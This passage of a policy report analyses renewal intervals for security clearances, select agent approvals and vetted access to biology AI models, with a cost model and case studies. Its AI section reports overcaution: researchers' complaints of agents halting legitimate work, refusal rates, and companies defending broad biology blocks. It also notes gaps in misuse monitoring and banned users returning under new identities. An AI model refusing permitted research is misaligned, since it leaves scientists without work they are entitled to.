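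That could happen if many people with Secret clearances leave within a few years, as young soldiers often do, because most alerts would then come early in the ten-year cycle. But many of these people would have left before their next reinvestigation, so the old system would never have caught them seven years later. The saving would be real only for the time they kept their access.

The comparison may also ignore other ways of learning about an incident. If a soldier tells his commander about an arrest the next morning, an automated alert that afternoon saves no time. The council separates alerts about new information from alerts about things the holder or someone else had already reported, but it doesn't say whether the department did the same when it calculated the savings.

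None of these figures measures c, the fraction of changes that monitoring catches, so the 80 percent in the example is an assumption. The pilot suggests that c was low for self-reporting, since more than a fifth of the people in it had something unreported. Counting alerts can't measure c for automated checks, because a missed change produces no alert. An agency could measure it by fully investigating a random sample of enrolled people and counting the problems that the automated checks had missed. Periodic reinvestigations used to allow a similar comparison, but the government has almost stopped ordering them. In February 2026 Czyz said that GAO expected to publish two reviews of continuous vetting that fall.

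### When renewal misses the change

The model's least realistic assumption is that every renewal finds every change. Suppose instead that each renewal has a probability d of finding a given change. The first renewal comes an average of T/2 after the change, and each renewal that misses it adds another T. The expected number of misses is (1 − d)/d, so the average staleness becomes T(1/d − 1/2). With a three-year period and a 50 percent chance of detection, that is four and a half years, compared with one and a half if detection were certain.

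Even this is optimistic, because it treats each renewal as an independent chance to detect a problem. If a person's drug use has never led to an arrest, the third records check will miss it for the same reason the first did.

The same problem affects the comparison between monitoring and a shorter period. The formula λ(1 − c)T/2 assumes that renewal will find whatever monitoring missed. That is reasonable if renewal includes interviews with colleagues, but not if it only repeats the monitoring's database searches.

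Suppose 80 percent of disqualifying changes leave a record. Automated checks find those changes immediately, while a yearly records check finds them after six months on average. Neither finds the other 20 percent. The automated checks are clearly better, although five-year renewal with 80 percent monitoring and yearly renewal with none are equal in the model. If each renewal includes an interview that reveals the other 20 percent, the approver learns of those changes after six months on average with yearly renewal, and after two and a half years with monitoring and five-year renewal. An approver that already has automated checks gains most from using renewals to ask about things no database records.

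Changes may also be spread unevenly over the approval period. A researcher may begin a new project within weeks of getting approval for the old one, and the approver's information will then be out of date for almost the whole period. If changes came, on average, a quarter of the way through a three-year period, the information would be out of date for an average of two and a quarter years by the end of it.

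Monitoring can also be slower than modelled because some records reach a database late. Staleness ends when the approver learns of a change, but the person may keep their access while staff investigate.

### Bruce Ivins and the limits of record checks

Bruce Ivins worked with anthrax at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that he had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Congress created the SRA after the attacks, and Ivins kept working with anthrax for years after it became compulsory, so he presumably passed it.

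He seems never to have had a criminal conviction, and outpatient treatment for mental illness doesn't make someone a restricted person. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later studied his medical records and appears to have reported in 2011 that he had a long history of serious mental illness and had told a therapist about a plan to poison someone. It also seems to have concluded that the Army could have learned enough to keep him out of the laboratory by following up on the information available to it. Even monthly searches of the FBI's databases could have missed all of this.

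Modern continuous vetting might also have missed it, because the automated checks would not normally include what a patient tells a therapist. Jones's *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation* lists seven categories of check: eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit and commercial data.

The three-year limit introduced after Ivins's death wouldn't have helped either. Renewing approvals more often would reveal new convictions sooner, but not what the panel found in his medical records.

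Disqualifying changes that leave no record can account for much of the total staleness. Suppose a fifth of disqualifying changes never reach a database, and the people concerned keep their access for another ten years on average. Average staleness is then four years with a five-year period and 2.4 years with a one-year period. By moving from the five-year period to the one-year period, the agency would carry out five times as many checks and reduce average staleness by 40 percent, compared with 80 percent in the simple model.

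Ivins's guilt is still disputed. He died of an overdose before anyone charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, maintaining that he had acted alone. It relied on his control of a flask of anthrax that investigators had linked genetically to the letters, his unusual late-night hours in the laboratory, and what it saw as attempts to mislead them. But a National Research Council committee that reviewed the science at the FBI's request concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. Some of his colleagues also doubted that he could have produced the powder in his laboratory without anyone noticing.

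The record checks had a weakness whether or not he was guilty, because the Army had reason to ask about his mental health and couldn't find out by searching FBI databases. But if he was innocent, the Army would have lost an experienced anthrax scientist by removing him and prevented nothing.

Other research institutions face the same gap. In *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research*, a meeting report prepared with the FBI, Berger, Roderick and colleagues (2014) warned that criminal background checks identify only some of the people who could cause harm, whether deliberately or by accident. They noted that some universities have set up threat assessment teams of staff from several offices and the campus or local police. If a supervisor, a student counsellor and a police officer each know about a different worrying incident, a team gives them a chance to connect the three.

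### Aaron Alexis and a change between reviews

On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He seems to have received the clearance in March 2008, while serving in the Navy. Under the ten-year cycle, his next reinvestigation would have been due in March 2018, about four and a half years after the attack.

At least two warning signs appeared in between. In September 2010, police in Texas reportedly arrested him after he fired a gun through the ceiling of his apartment, but prosecutors did not charge him. On August 7, 2013, he seems to have told police in Rhode Island that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations through his body. His employer apparently took him off work for a few days and then let him return.

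A shorter validity period would have helped with the first sign but probably not the second. A five-year review in March 2013 should have found the 2010 arrest, six months before the attack, though the Navy might still have let him keep his clearance because there was no charge. The shooting came only 40 days after the call to the Rhode Island police, so a yearly review on a random date would have had about an 11 percent chance of falling between the two. Even then, the reviewer would have had to find a police report that involved no arrest, or ask the employer the right question.

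Automated criminal record checks would also have been more useful for the first sign, because an arrest normally creates a record. An event report was the most likely way to catch the second. The employer had seen enough to take him off the job, but it doesn't appear to have told the government why.

The Defense Department's Internal Review Team studied Alexis's record alongside earlier attacks by insiders, including a 2012 case in which a soldier shot his battalion commander. In March 2014 the department announced automated reviews of everyone with a clearance, which would raise an alert if, for example, police arrested one of them (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014). At that stage the reviews were to supplement periodic reinvestigations, and a new centre would help analyse the results.

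The DoD Independent Review Team's *Security From Within* (2013) also recommended continuous evaluation, but its first recommendation was to reduce the number of people with Secret clearances and tie each clearance more closely to what the person needed to know. In the model, halving the number of holders halves the number of unseen cases, as does halving the validity period. Having fewer holders also reduces the number of renewals, while a shorter period increases it.

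The model leaves out mistakes in the original decision. Police in Seattle had arrested Alexis in 2004 for shooting out a car's tyres, but the report from his background investigation appears to have said that he deflated them, without mentioning a gun. His file was apparently wrong from the first day of his clearance, five years before the call to the Rhode Island police. The federal employees' union AFGE blamed the use of contractors for background investigations, arguing that they make more money by finishing quickly. The union had an interest in bringing this work back to government employees, but investigators who rush are more likely to miss details such as the gun.

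## What renewal costs and how to balance it

Cutting a validity period from three years to one triples the number of renewals. Approvers pay for the extra checks, but much of the burden falls on holders and laboratories, who have more paperwork and whose work stops while they wait. Some scientists give up regulated research. If reviewers have too many renewals to get through, they may approve people without looking closely and so catch fewer problems at each renewal.

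### The price of a check

A records search is cheap. In the 2012 cost analysis of the select agent rule, each security risk assessment (SRA) cost $240. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents spend far more on checking their own staff. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues asked researchers, biosafety staff, public health laboratories and companies what the select agent rules cost them. These groups reported that background checks and suitability assessments for Tier 1 work cost over $2,000 a person in some cases. Institutions had involved health services, lawyers, personnel departments and local police, and some paid for a yearly psychiatric review of each person.

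Only part of that $2,000 would rise with a shorter validity period. A laboratory that already reviews its Tier 1 staff every year would continue to do so whether the FBI repeated its search every three years or every two.

The holder's time is harder to price. A doctor can renew a licence online in minutes, but companies with foreign employees used to have to prepare a new export application every two years. Holders may also object to the vetting itself. University officials told Berger and colleagues that Tier 1 researchers found the suitability assessments intrusive. None of the officials had seen a researcher drop out to avoid the assessments, though they thought resentment of the programme played a part in some decisions to leave the field.

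### The 2018 clearance backlog

The US government's backlog of background investigations peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, according to DCSA. Many of these were renewals. The National Background Investigations Bureau's *Report on Backlog of Personnel Security Clearance Investigations*, written for Congress, counted 178,500 pending reinvestigations of clearance holders that October and 288,827 initial investigations. Reinvestigations made up 38 percent of these clearance cases. Miller (2018), a former deputy director of the bureau, put their share of all pending investigations at about 28 percent in *2018 State of the Security Clearance Process*.

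The table shows how long the bureau took, on average, over the cases it finished between July and September 2018.

| Clearance | Initial investigation | Reinvestigation |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 378 days | 518 days |
| Secret | 183 days | 260 days |

Reinvestigations were only one cause of the backlog. The National Background Investigations Bureau blamed a shortage of investigators, computer systems that needed replacing and standards from 2012 that had made each case more complex. It also said that some of the pending cases were a normal workload. Cancelling every reinvestigation would still have left almost 290,000 initial clearance investigations.

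But the bureau had a limited number of investigators, and checking people who already had access left them less time for people waiting for it. Garry Reid, a Defense Department official, said that some people had waited nearly two years for a Top Secret clearance, although the goal for the investigation was 80 days. Ferdinando's *DoD Pledges to Improve Background Investigation Procedures* reports that he also said military units were deploying without enough cleared intelligence analysts.

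The government responded partly by renewing less often. In 2017 the Department of the Navy began ordering Top Secret reinvestigations after six years instead of five. A memorandum of June 2018 then allowed the government to defer reinvestigations, although clearance holders still had to submit the questionnaire (DCSA, 2020). HSToday reported that the backlog fell from almost 715,000 cases in January 2018 to about 565,000 in February 2019, and that officials gave the memorandum some of the credit. It is hard to say how much the deferrals contributed, because the bureau had increased its workforce from 5,843 investigators in October 2016 to more than 8,700 two years later. DCSA, which took over the work in October 2019, later reported a stable 188,000 cases.

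This episode shows how an overloaded system can lengthen an interval without anyone deciding that the longer interval is safe. If the Navy ordered a Top Secret reinvestigation after six years and the bureau took the average 518 days, almost seven and a half years passed between one completed investigation and the next, although the statutory interval was still five years.

Investigations are now much faster. Between April and June 2026, initial investigations for high-risk positions took 82 days on average, against a target of 45, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The fastest 90 percent took 67 days, down from 157 three quarters earlier. The whole vetting process takes longer. The number of cases waiting at DCSA rose from 101,000 to 121,000 during the quarter, partly because investigators had to follow up alerts from continuous vetting. Ending reinvestigations has therefore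 not ended the work of checking people who already have access, but investigators now spend that time on people with an alert, which is probably a better use of it.

### Late renewals and lapses

The effect of a late renewal depends on whether the old approval stays in force. The people waiting for reinvestigation in 2018 already had access, so the delay mainly left the government with older information about them. But a select agent approval expires, so a researcher whose renewal is late has to stop work.

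Most evidence on SRA waiting times concerns new staff. Stakeholders told Berger and colleagues that an SRA could take one to a few months for a US citizen and much longer for a foreign national. Until approval arrives, an approved colleague has to escort the newcomer wherever select agents are accessible, so the newcomer can contribute little. Some laboratories had stopped hiring foreign scientists because they couldn't afford to pay them during the wait. Delays are especially difficult for grant-funded work because grants limit how much money a laboratory can carry over to the next year.

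A repeat SRA should be quicker than the first, but researchers submit the renewal form only in the last 90 days of their approval. If the FBI and the agencies took four months, even someone who applied on the first of those days would lose access for about a month.

Accidental lapses are the least documented drawback of renewal. Many laboratories let their select agent registrations lapse after the 2005 rules, but they did so deliberately, to avoid the expense. The nearest evidence is on mistakes in clearance paperwork. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA rejected 2.9 percent of cases in the April to June quarter of 2026, for reasons such as missing fingerprints or an incomplete form, and that each took an average of 12.5 days to correct. A delay of that length does no harm if the holder applies two months early, but causes a lapse if the approval expires in a week.

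### Effects on pathogen research

The best-known study of the select agent rules found that research became much more expensive after they took effect, but it can't show how much of the increase came from renewals. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) analysed the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress passed the two laws. For comparison, it used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover. The table gives the results as Morse reported them in *Pathogen Security* (2015).

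| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose, but funding rose faster. The unregulated bacterium also became about 1.5 times as expensive to study. After adjusting for that increase, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

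Morse, who worked at the CDC, one of the agencies that enforce the rules, argued that the rules alone could not explain the rise. The study did not account for the kind of research each group did, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. A sudden increase in funding could have lowered the figures too, because laboratories take years to turn new money into papers.

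Renewals can explain very little of what the study, published in 2010, measured. Congress created the SRA in 2002, and approvals then lasted five years, so nobody would have needed to renew before 2007. The study measured almost entirely the effects of starting to comply and of working under the rules from day to day.

Scientists' accounts also mix several burdens. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork doubled the time their work took. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that getting into her high-containment laboratory took about a month in 1998 and easily six to nine months by 2010. That included medical and psychological tests, and the Army had added its own rules.

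Morse cites two surveys on the select agent rules. In the first, from 2004 and 2005, more than 20 percent of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40 percent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In the later survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents considered the security risk assessment (SRA) the most effective part of the rules. The surveys suggest that researchers object more to inventories, building work and paperwork than to a background check every few years.

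The evidence on whether security requirements make people less willing to do the work is mostly anecdotal. Berger and colleagues reported that at a 2013 workshop on the revised rules, about five administrators or researchers said they had destroyed their samples of the SARS virus after it became a select agent. Participants also said that administrative work left biosafety officers less time to train scientists in safe procedures. If so, heavier security requirements may have made accidents more likely, a risk that budgets don't include.

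Several public health and veterinary laboratories later gave up Tier 1 work or left the programme, partly because of the cost of checking staff. Their workspaces are open and shared, so they would have had to enrol nearly everyone. Berger and colleagues spoke to too few people to tell how common this was. They also noted that most earlier studies predated the 2012 rules and couldn't separate the effects of regulation from those of changes in funding.

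The number of people approved for access has also fallen, from more than 13,000 at the end of December 2012, the month the three-year limit took effect, to 8,902 at the end of 2024. Shorter approvals may have contributed, but the Tier 1 requirements came in at about the same time, and many institutions deliberately reduced the number of staff with access. Changes to the list of agents and to research funding could also have contributed.

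Some of this may not be a loss. Fewer people with access means fewer out-of-date approvals, and *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) suggests that the government expects, and may even want, some laboratories to choose other organisms. Wells and colleagues worry that the country will have less expertise when an outbreak comes. They also point out that no mechanism exists for evaluating whether the rules reduce risk, so nobody can weigh the lost research against a measured benefit.

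### When reviewers approve too readily

Renewal works only if reviewers are willing to refuse it. Evidence from companies, which periodically review whether employees still need their access to computer systems, suggests that reviewers often aren't. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) wrote that reviewers "only marginally revoke authorizations", and attributed this to reviews that are hard to use. An earlier interview study by Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov identified the scale, frequency and technical complexity of reviews as problems, along with human error.

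Baumer's group interviewed ten experts and then tested a preset answer on 102 people. The preset answer saved them time, reduced their stress and significantly changed how they revoked access. But faster reviews were not necessarily better, and Baumer (2024) told a conference that improving quality would take more work. If a preset answer can change what reviewers decide, they probably aren't judging every case on its merits. Two of the study's authors work for Nexis, a company that appears to sell access management software.

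Neither study tested whether the same reviewers become more careless when they have more renewals to handle. The risk also varies between systems. The FBI's database search for select agents should work equally well however many cases it handles in a day, but an official who has to judge whether a project description still matches the original approval is more likely to tire.

A shorter approval period could lose its benefit if the extra work makes reviewers less careful. Suppose reviewers handling two-year renewals have an 80 percent chance of noticing a given disqualifying change. In the staleness model, which allows for missed changes, average staleness is then a year and a half. If yearly renewals double the reviewers' workload and their chance of noticing the change falls to 50 percent, average staleness is still a year and a half.

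### Balancing the two costs

A simple formula shows how renewal costs and the harm from out-of-date approvals determine the best interval. Let K be the cost of one renewal and L the expected harm if one ineligible person keeps access undetected for a year. As before, T is the validity period in years and λ is the share of holders who become ineligible each year.

Each holder renews once every T years, so renewal costs K/T a year. If every renewal finds every change, the share of holders with an unseen change is λT/2, and the expected harm per holder is λLT/2 a year. The total is

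K/T + λLT/2.

A longer period reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when K/T² equals λL/2. Solving for T gives the best interval:

T* = √(2K/(λL)).

At that interval the two terms are equal, so the approver spends as much on renewals as it expects to lose through out-of-date approvals.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of L for select agents, but the formula can be solved for the value of L that would make a given period the best one. The table gives illustrative figures, assuming λ is 0.5 percent. One column uses the $240 price of an SRA, and the other uses $2,000, roughly what some institutions spent on Tier 1 staff checks.

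| Validity period | L if a renewal costs $240 | L if a renewal costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $96,000 | $800,000 |
| 3 years | About $10,700 | About $89,000 |
| 5 years | $3,840 | $32,000 |
| 10 years | $960 | $8,000 |

When a renewal costs $240, three years is the best interval if a year of undetected access by an ineligible holder does about $10,700 of expected harm. Renewals then cost $80 per holder each year, and the expected harm is the same amount. The old five-year limit would have been best if that year of access did only $3,840 of expected harm.

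### Objections to the formula

The most serious difficulty is that nearly all of L comes from the tiny chance of a catastrophe. Most people who become ineligible, such as a scientist whose visa has run out, would never misuse a pathogen, but one of them might. Suppose an attack would cost $10 billion, and an ineligible person with access has a one in a million chance of carrying one out in a given year. L is then $10,000, and the best interval is about 3.1 years. No data set is large enough to distinguish that chance from one in 10,000, which would make L $1 million and the best interval less than four months.

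K is also too low if it covers only the government's check. Suppose one renewal in ten arrives late and keeps a researcher out of the laboratory for a month, at a cost of $8,000. That adds an average of $800 to every renewal, raising K from $240 to $1,040. The best interval roughly doubles, from three years to a little over six. Including the cost of scientists leaving the field would lengthen it further, but only departures caused by renewals belong in K, because those caused by the vetting requirement itself don't depend on how often people renew.

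The rate of disqualifying change, λ, is also poorly known, though this matters less. Rough estimates from select agents and security clearances range from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent a year. With L at $10,700 and K at $240, the best interval would be 4.7 years at the lower rate and 1.9 years at the higher one. An agency should use the same definition of ineligibility for λ and L. Counting people with overdue debts, for example, raises λ but makes the average harm, L, much lower.

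Because the formula takes a square root, errors in L matter less than these uncertainties suggest. An agency that underestimates L by a factor of four will choose an interval twice as long as the best one, but its total costs will be only 25 percent above the minimum. If L is a hundred times as high as the agency thinks, total costs will be about five times the minimum. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for ordinary fraud or carelessness, but a poor one when nobody can estimate the probability of a danger to within a factor of a hundred.

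It also helps compare groups of holders without knowing L exactly. If one group's access could cause four times as much harm as another's, and everything else is equal, its interval should be half as long. A single period for everyone will be too long for the first group or too short for the second.

### How monitoring changes the best interval

If monitoring catches a fraction c of changes, the best interval becomes √(2K/(λ(1 − c)L)). A three-year interval lengthens to about 4.2 years if monitoring catches half the changes, and to about 6.7 years if it catches 80 percent.

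The formula also gives a limit on what monitoring is worth. In the three-year example, renewals and expected harm together cost $160 per holder each year. With 80 percent monitoring and the longer interval, they cost about $72. The agency would therefore save money if monitoring cost less than about $88 per holder a year, including the time staff spend on false alarms. For a more hazardous kind of access, with L at $1 million, the limit would be about $860.

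These figures assume that renewal finds whatever monitoring misses, which it won't if it only repeats the same database searches.

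## Approval periods for scientific AI and controlled research data

OpenAI's public terms for vetted access to its biology models give no end date for approvals. Customers have to report changes, and OpenAI can ask for more information or cut off access at any time. In the closest scientific precedent, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) appears to approve access to sensitive human genetic data for one year at a time, and researchers who want to continue must report how they have used the data. The table compares NIH's system with three of OpenAI's programmes.

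| Programme | Who receives the approval | What the approver checks first | What can prompt a review | Published period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | An organisation | The applicant's identity and authority, and the research purpose | A reported change or misuse, or OpenAI's own decision | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | An organisation, which then adds its users | Mission, use case, governance and control of access | Signs of misuse, security problems, a new purpose or a request for a higher tier | None |
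| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | An institution with a service agreement | Biosafety, security and the intended use | Signs of abuse | None |
| NIH, controlled-access genomic data | A researcher, together with their institution | The project, and whether it fits the participants' consent | Renewal, a change of project or institution, or a security incident | Apparently 1 year |

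OpenAI may have an approval period that it doesn't publish. For example, an agreement with a drug company could include an expiry date, or staff could review every customer once a year.

### Trusted access for biology research

This programme lets organisations use OpenAI's mainline models for biology. The terms were the same in June and September 2026. OpenAI requires customers to report material changes for as long as they use the programme, so an approval seems to last until the customer stops using it or OpenAI ends it.

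The duty to report changes extends beyond material ones. One sentence covers only material changes, but under the next, failing to report any changed information is a material breach of the agreement. The person who signs the form also promises to write immediately on learning that something in it is no longer accurate. A company that replaces its named contact might reasonably think the change too minor to report, but would be in breach under the stricter wording.

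Customers must report suspected or actual misuse, unauthorised access or a violation of the terms within 24 hours. Security clearance holders normally get three business days, but they have to report much more about their lives. The virologist's fraud indictment in month 20 isn't misuse of the AI model, so her company would have to tell OpenAI only if the indictment made something on the form untrue.

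The customer might still catch the problem through its own controls. Customers must name someone to oversee the programme. In its terms, OpenAI also asks them to confirm that they have basic protections against insiders, such as periodic access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. The access review is the only periodic review in the terms, and customers carry it out on their own staff. OpenAI sets no interval for it, so one company could review its users every quarter and another every five years.

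OpenAI can suspend or terminate access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or demand more documents before letting a customer continue. It can also change the terms by posting a new version, which normally takes effect immediately. Customers accept the new terms by continuing to use the programme. OpenAI could therefore add an expiry date to existing approvals without negotiating with each customer.

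### GPT-Rosalind

Organisations approved to use GPT-Rosalind get a model that refuses far fewer questions. Infobae reported that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 29.2 percent of questions in a test of biological risk knowledge, about three times as many as the newest version of GPT-Rosalind, GPT-Rosalind-6. GPT-Rosalind-6 also answered more questions correctly, 78.3 percent against 63.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI scored each model on its most common answer from 32 attempts and didn't count refusals as correct.

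The applicant must pass a government ID check and supply basic business information, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. OpenAI also considers whether the organisation's research has a clear public benefit and whether the organisation removes people's access promptly. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work such as biodefence and preparing for epidemics.

Once OpenAI has approved an organisation, the organisation's administrators add individual scientists. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that they can enter email addresses or upload a list, then give those users permission to use the model. The organisation therefore has to judge which of its scientists have a legitimate need, whereas in the select agent system the FBI checks every scientist.

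As of November 2026, GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and uses the older 5.5 model with additional safeguards. Research is for frontier biology and includes the new model. An organisation with Discovery approval needs another review before it can use Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, so it relies more on the original approval in Research, the less restricted tier.

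Approval to use the model in ChatGPT doesn't extend to the API, which lets customers connect the model to their own software. Customers can build internal research tools on the API but can't offer the model to outsiders. A laboratory also can't rely on another department's approval just because both use the same university's email addresses.

OpenAI handles new versions of its Rosalind model differently for API and ChatGPT Enterprise customers. API customers approved for an older version don't automatically get the latest one, much as an exporter needs permission to share more advanced technology. ChatGPT Enterprise customers get a two-week preview, during which the new model is off unless their own administrator turns it on. This gives them time to reconsider who should have the model, but OpenAI doesn't present it as a new review of the customer.

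OpenAI released three versions of GPT-Rosalind between April and October 2026. It kept the same eligibility requirements for the latest one, but it reassesses the hazard at each release. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers several tests that weren't in the system card for version 5.5, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells.

OpenAI relies on monitoring between approval decisions. Its system card for version 5.5 lists automated classifiers, patterns in account or organisation activity, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. OpenAI's more widely available flagship models have automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time, but it chose not to use them for this version. It can narrow an organisation's access, require it to fix a security problem, or revoke the approval. Monitoring should work best when a user asks for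 something unrelated to the approved project. If a scientist were indicted but kept asking the same questions, the classifiers would not detect the change.

The Life Science Research Special Access Program has the least detailed public terms. Institutions apply through their account representative, and OpenAI says only that it considers governance and safety indicators and continues to monitor for abuse.

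### Offers that last up to twelve months

Two of OpenAI's offers to academics have an end date, but it limits how long they are free. OpenAI announced the Rosalind Academic Plan on October 15, 2026, in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. It gives selected laboratories up to 30 ChatGPT Business seats for up to 12 months, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). Laboratories at US universities can apply through their principal investigator or another designated leader, and must pass a trusted access review before using the biology model.

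An approval may outlast a free offer. After 12 months OpenAI could review the laboratory again, or it could start charging without a review. If it reviewed the laboratory when charging began, the laboratory would already expect some paperwork.

Under the other offer, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI approves individuals. Faculty members and postdoctoral researchers can get three free ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months, one for themselves and two for collaborators. They must belong to an eligible institution and have published relevant research in the past three years. The seats are ordinary subscriptions and don't give access to a less restricted biology model. The offer still shows that OpenAI can check an academic's position and recent publications, which are useful evidence of affiliation and competence.

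### Anthropic and specialised models

Anthropic's most detailed public instructions on vetting are for its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some of Claude's restrictions for security work. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an organisation submits one application with details of itself and the applicant, a description of its work and a declaration that it has the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It places the organisation in the highest tier for which it qualifies, and the organisation's administrators assign seats. The instructions set no date for applying again.

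Independent researchers can also apply to this programme, but only for its Defense tier. Individuals are harder to vet, and Anthropic has dealt with this by giving them a narrower scope rather than excluding them. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, an organisation needs a separate application to use the programme on behalf of clients. Anthropic also generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations' internal work.

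An expiry date would have little effect on access to some specialised biology models because users run them on their own computers. Google DeepMind appears to give the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, to academics who apply and agree to non-commercial use. Google could withdraw its permission, but it couldn't remove a copy that someone had kept. The Arc Institute seems to have gone further with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It published the weights for anyone to download, so users have no approval to renew. It tried to limit the danger by leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

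### One-year approvals for genomic data

NIH holds genetic and medical data from people who volunteered for research. It removes their names, but someone might still identify them from their DNA, so it restricts access to much of the data. Under what appear to be the current rules, a senior researcher applies for particular datasets and describes a project. An official who can sign for the researcher's institution must also approve the application. An NIH committee then checks that the project fits the participants' consent. If participants agreed only to cancer research, for example, the committee shouldn't approve a study of intelligence.

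The approval seems to last one year. To renew it, the researcher reports on progress, publications, future plans and any violations of the terms, and the institution signs again. A researcher who has finished must close the project and destroy the data. A researcher who moves to another university generally has to apply again through the new one, and collaborators at other institutions need approval through their own.

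This system would handle two of the virologist's three changes well. Her move in month 4 would require a new application, and her new project in month 10 would need NIH's agreement or, at the latest, come up at her next renewal. NIH wouldn't normally ask about the fraud indictment. For the select agent check, the FBI searches for indictments every three years but doesn't ask what the scientist is working on.

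NIH's renewal also relies heavily on the researcher's own account. Once someone has downloaded the data, NIH can't easily see what they do with it or confirm that they have deleted every copy. An AI provider that runs the model on its own systems has better information. If its privacy terms allowed, it could compare a customer's description of the past year's work with the questions the customer's scientists asked.

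The danger is also different, because NIH is mainly protecting the privacy and wishes of the people who gave their DNA, and misuse of their data is unlikely to kill anyone. NIH's system is evidence that universities can manage yearly reviews of research projects, but not that yearly reviews are frequent enough for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### Customers who order DNA

Companies that make DNA to order also vet their customers, because someone could order part of a dangerous virus. US guidance from 2023 seems to tie most of this vetting to individual orders. If a requested sequence matches a pathogen or toxin of concern, the company should verify the customer and find out why they want it. The guidance doesn't appear to set an interval for rechecking established customers. A laboratory would therefore face frequent questions if it often ordered sequences of concern, but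 might go years without any if it ordered harmless DNA.

### Researchers' complaints

Most complaints about vetted access come from people who can't get it. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, a biomedical researcher described leaving the company's Codex agent to work overnight before a deadline in August. The agent stopped and displayed a warning about biological research and an invitation to apply for trusted access. The researcher asked to see whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same warning.

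A virologist in Taiwan said OpenAI had blocked a question about whether the acidity inside a cell changes while a virus replicates. The virologist pays for a personal account, and the university has no institutional one. OpenAI's form accepts organisations without an account number, but the applicant must have authority to act for the organisation, which a single scientist may not have. The Rosalind Academic Plan is for US universities, so it wouldn't help.

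Others complained that they couldn't get help proofreading a manuscript, or that a safety check slowed every step of their diabetes research. These accounts give examples of the problems but don't show how common they are, since nobody verified them and people whose access works have little reason to post. They are also about eligibility and blocked questions rather than renewal. A longer approval period would not help the virologist in Taiwan, who has no approval to extend.

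The companies say broad restrictions let them release powerful models sooner. Anthropic argues in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company started with a very broad block on biology and later consulted experts, rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the system that applies them. Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's life sciences product lead, told reporters that the company limits GPT-Rosalind to get the most use from the model while reducing the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*.

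In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had tried to use Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. One involved a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. It banned the accounts, but the operator of the platform they had used later regained access with new identities. Requiring renewal wouldn't stop someone who returns under another name, so the provider also needs to verify identity reliably before first granting access.

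In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's safeguards kept the researcher off its more capable models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help. It also acknowledged that such research can help scientists spot natural strains that might cause a pandemic. The topic alone didn't show whether the work was legitimate, so a reviewer would have needed to understand the project and its setting.

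A PhD student in immunology in the United States, who had already given OpenAI identification, asked on the OpenAI forum why individuals couldn't apply for trusted access. The student proposed a yearly verification with a background check, proof of work in biology, an automatic search for publications and a questionnaire. The student would accept, in return for being allowed to apply, more frequent checks than a select agent researcher faces.

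## What interval would fit hazardous scientific AI

No single interval suits vetted AI access, because the facts behind an approval change at different speeds and some are far easier for a provider to check than others. A provider could automatically confirm a researcher's employer every month, but it can't search the FBI's records. Checking each fact on its own schedule would fit better, although it would be more complicated than renewing everything once a year, and about as much work.

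### How AI access differs from the older systems

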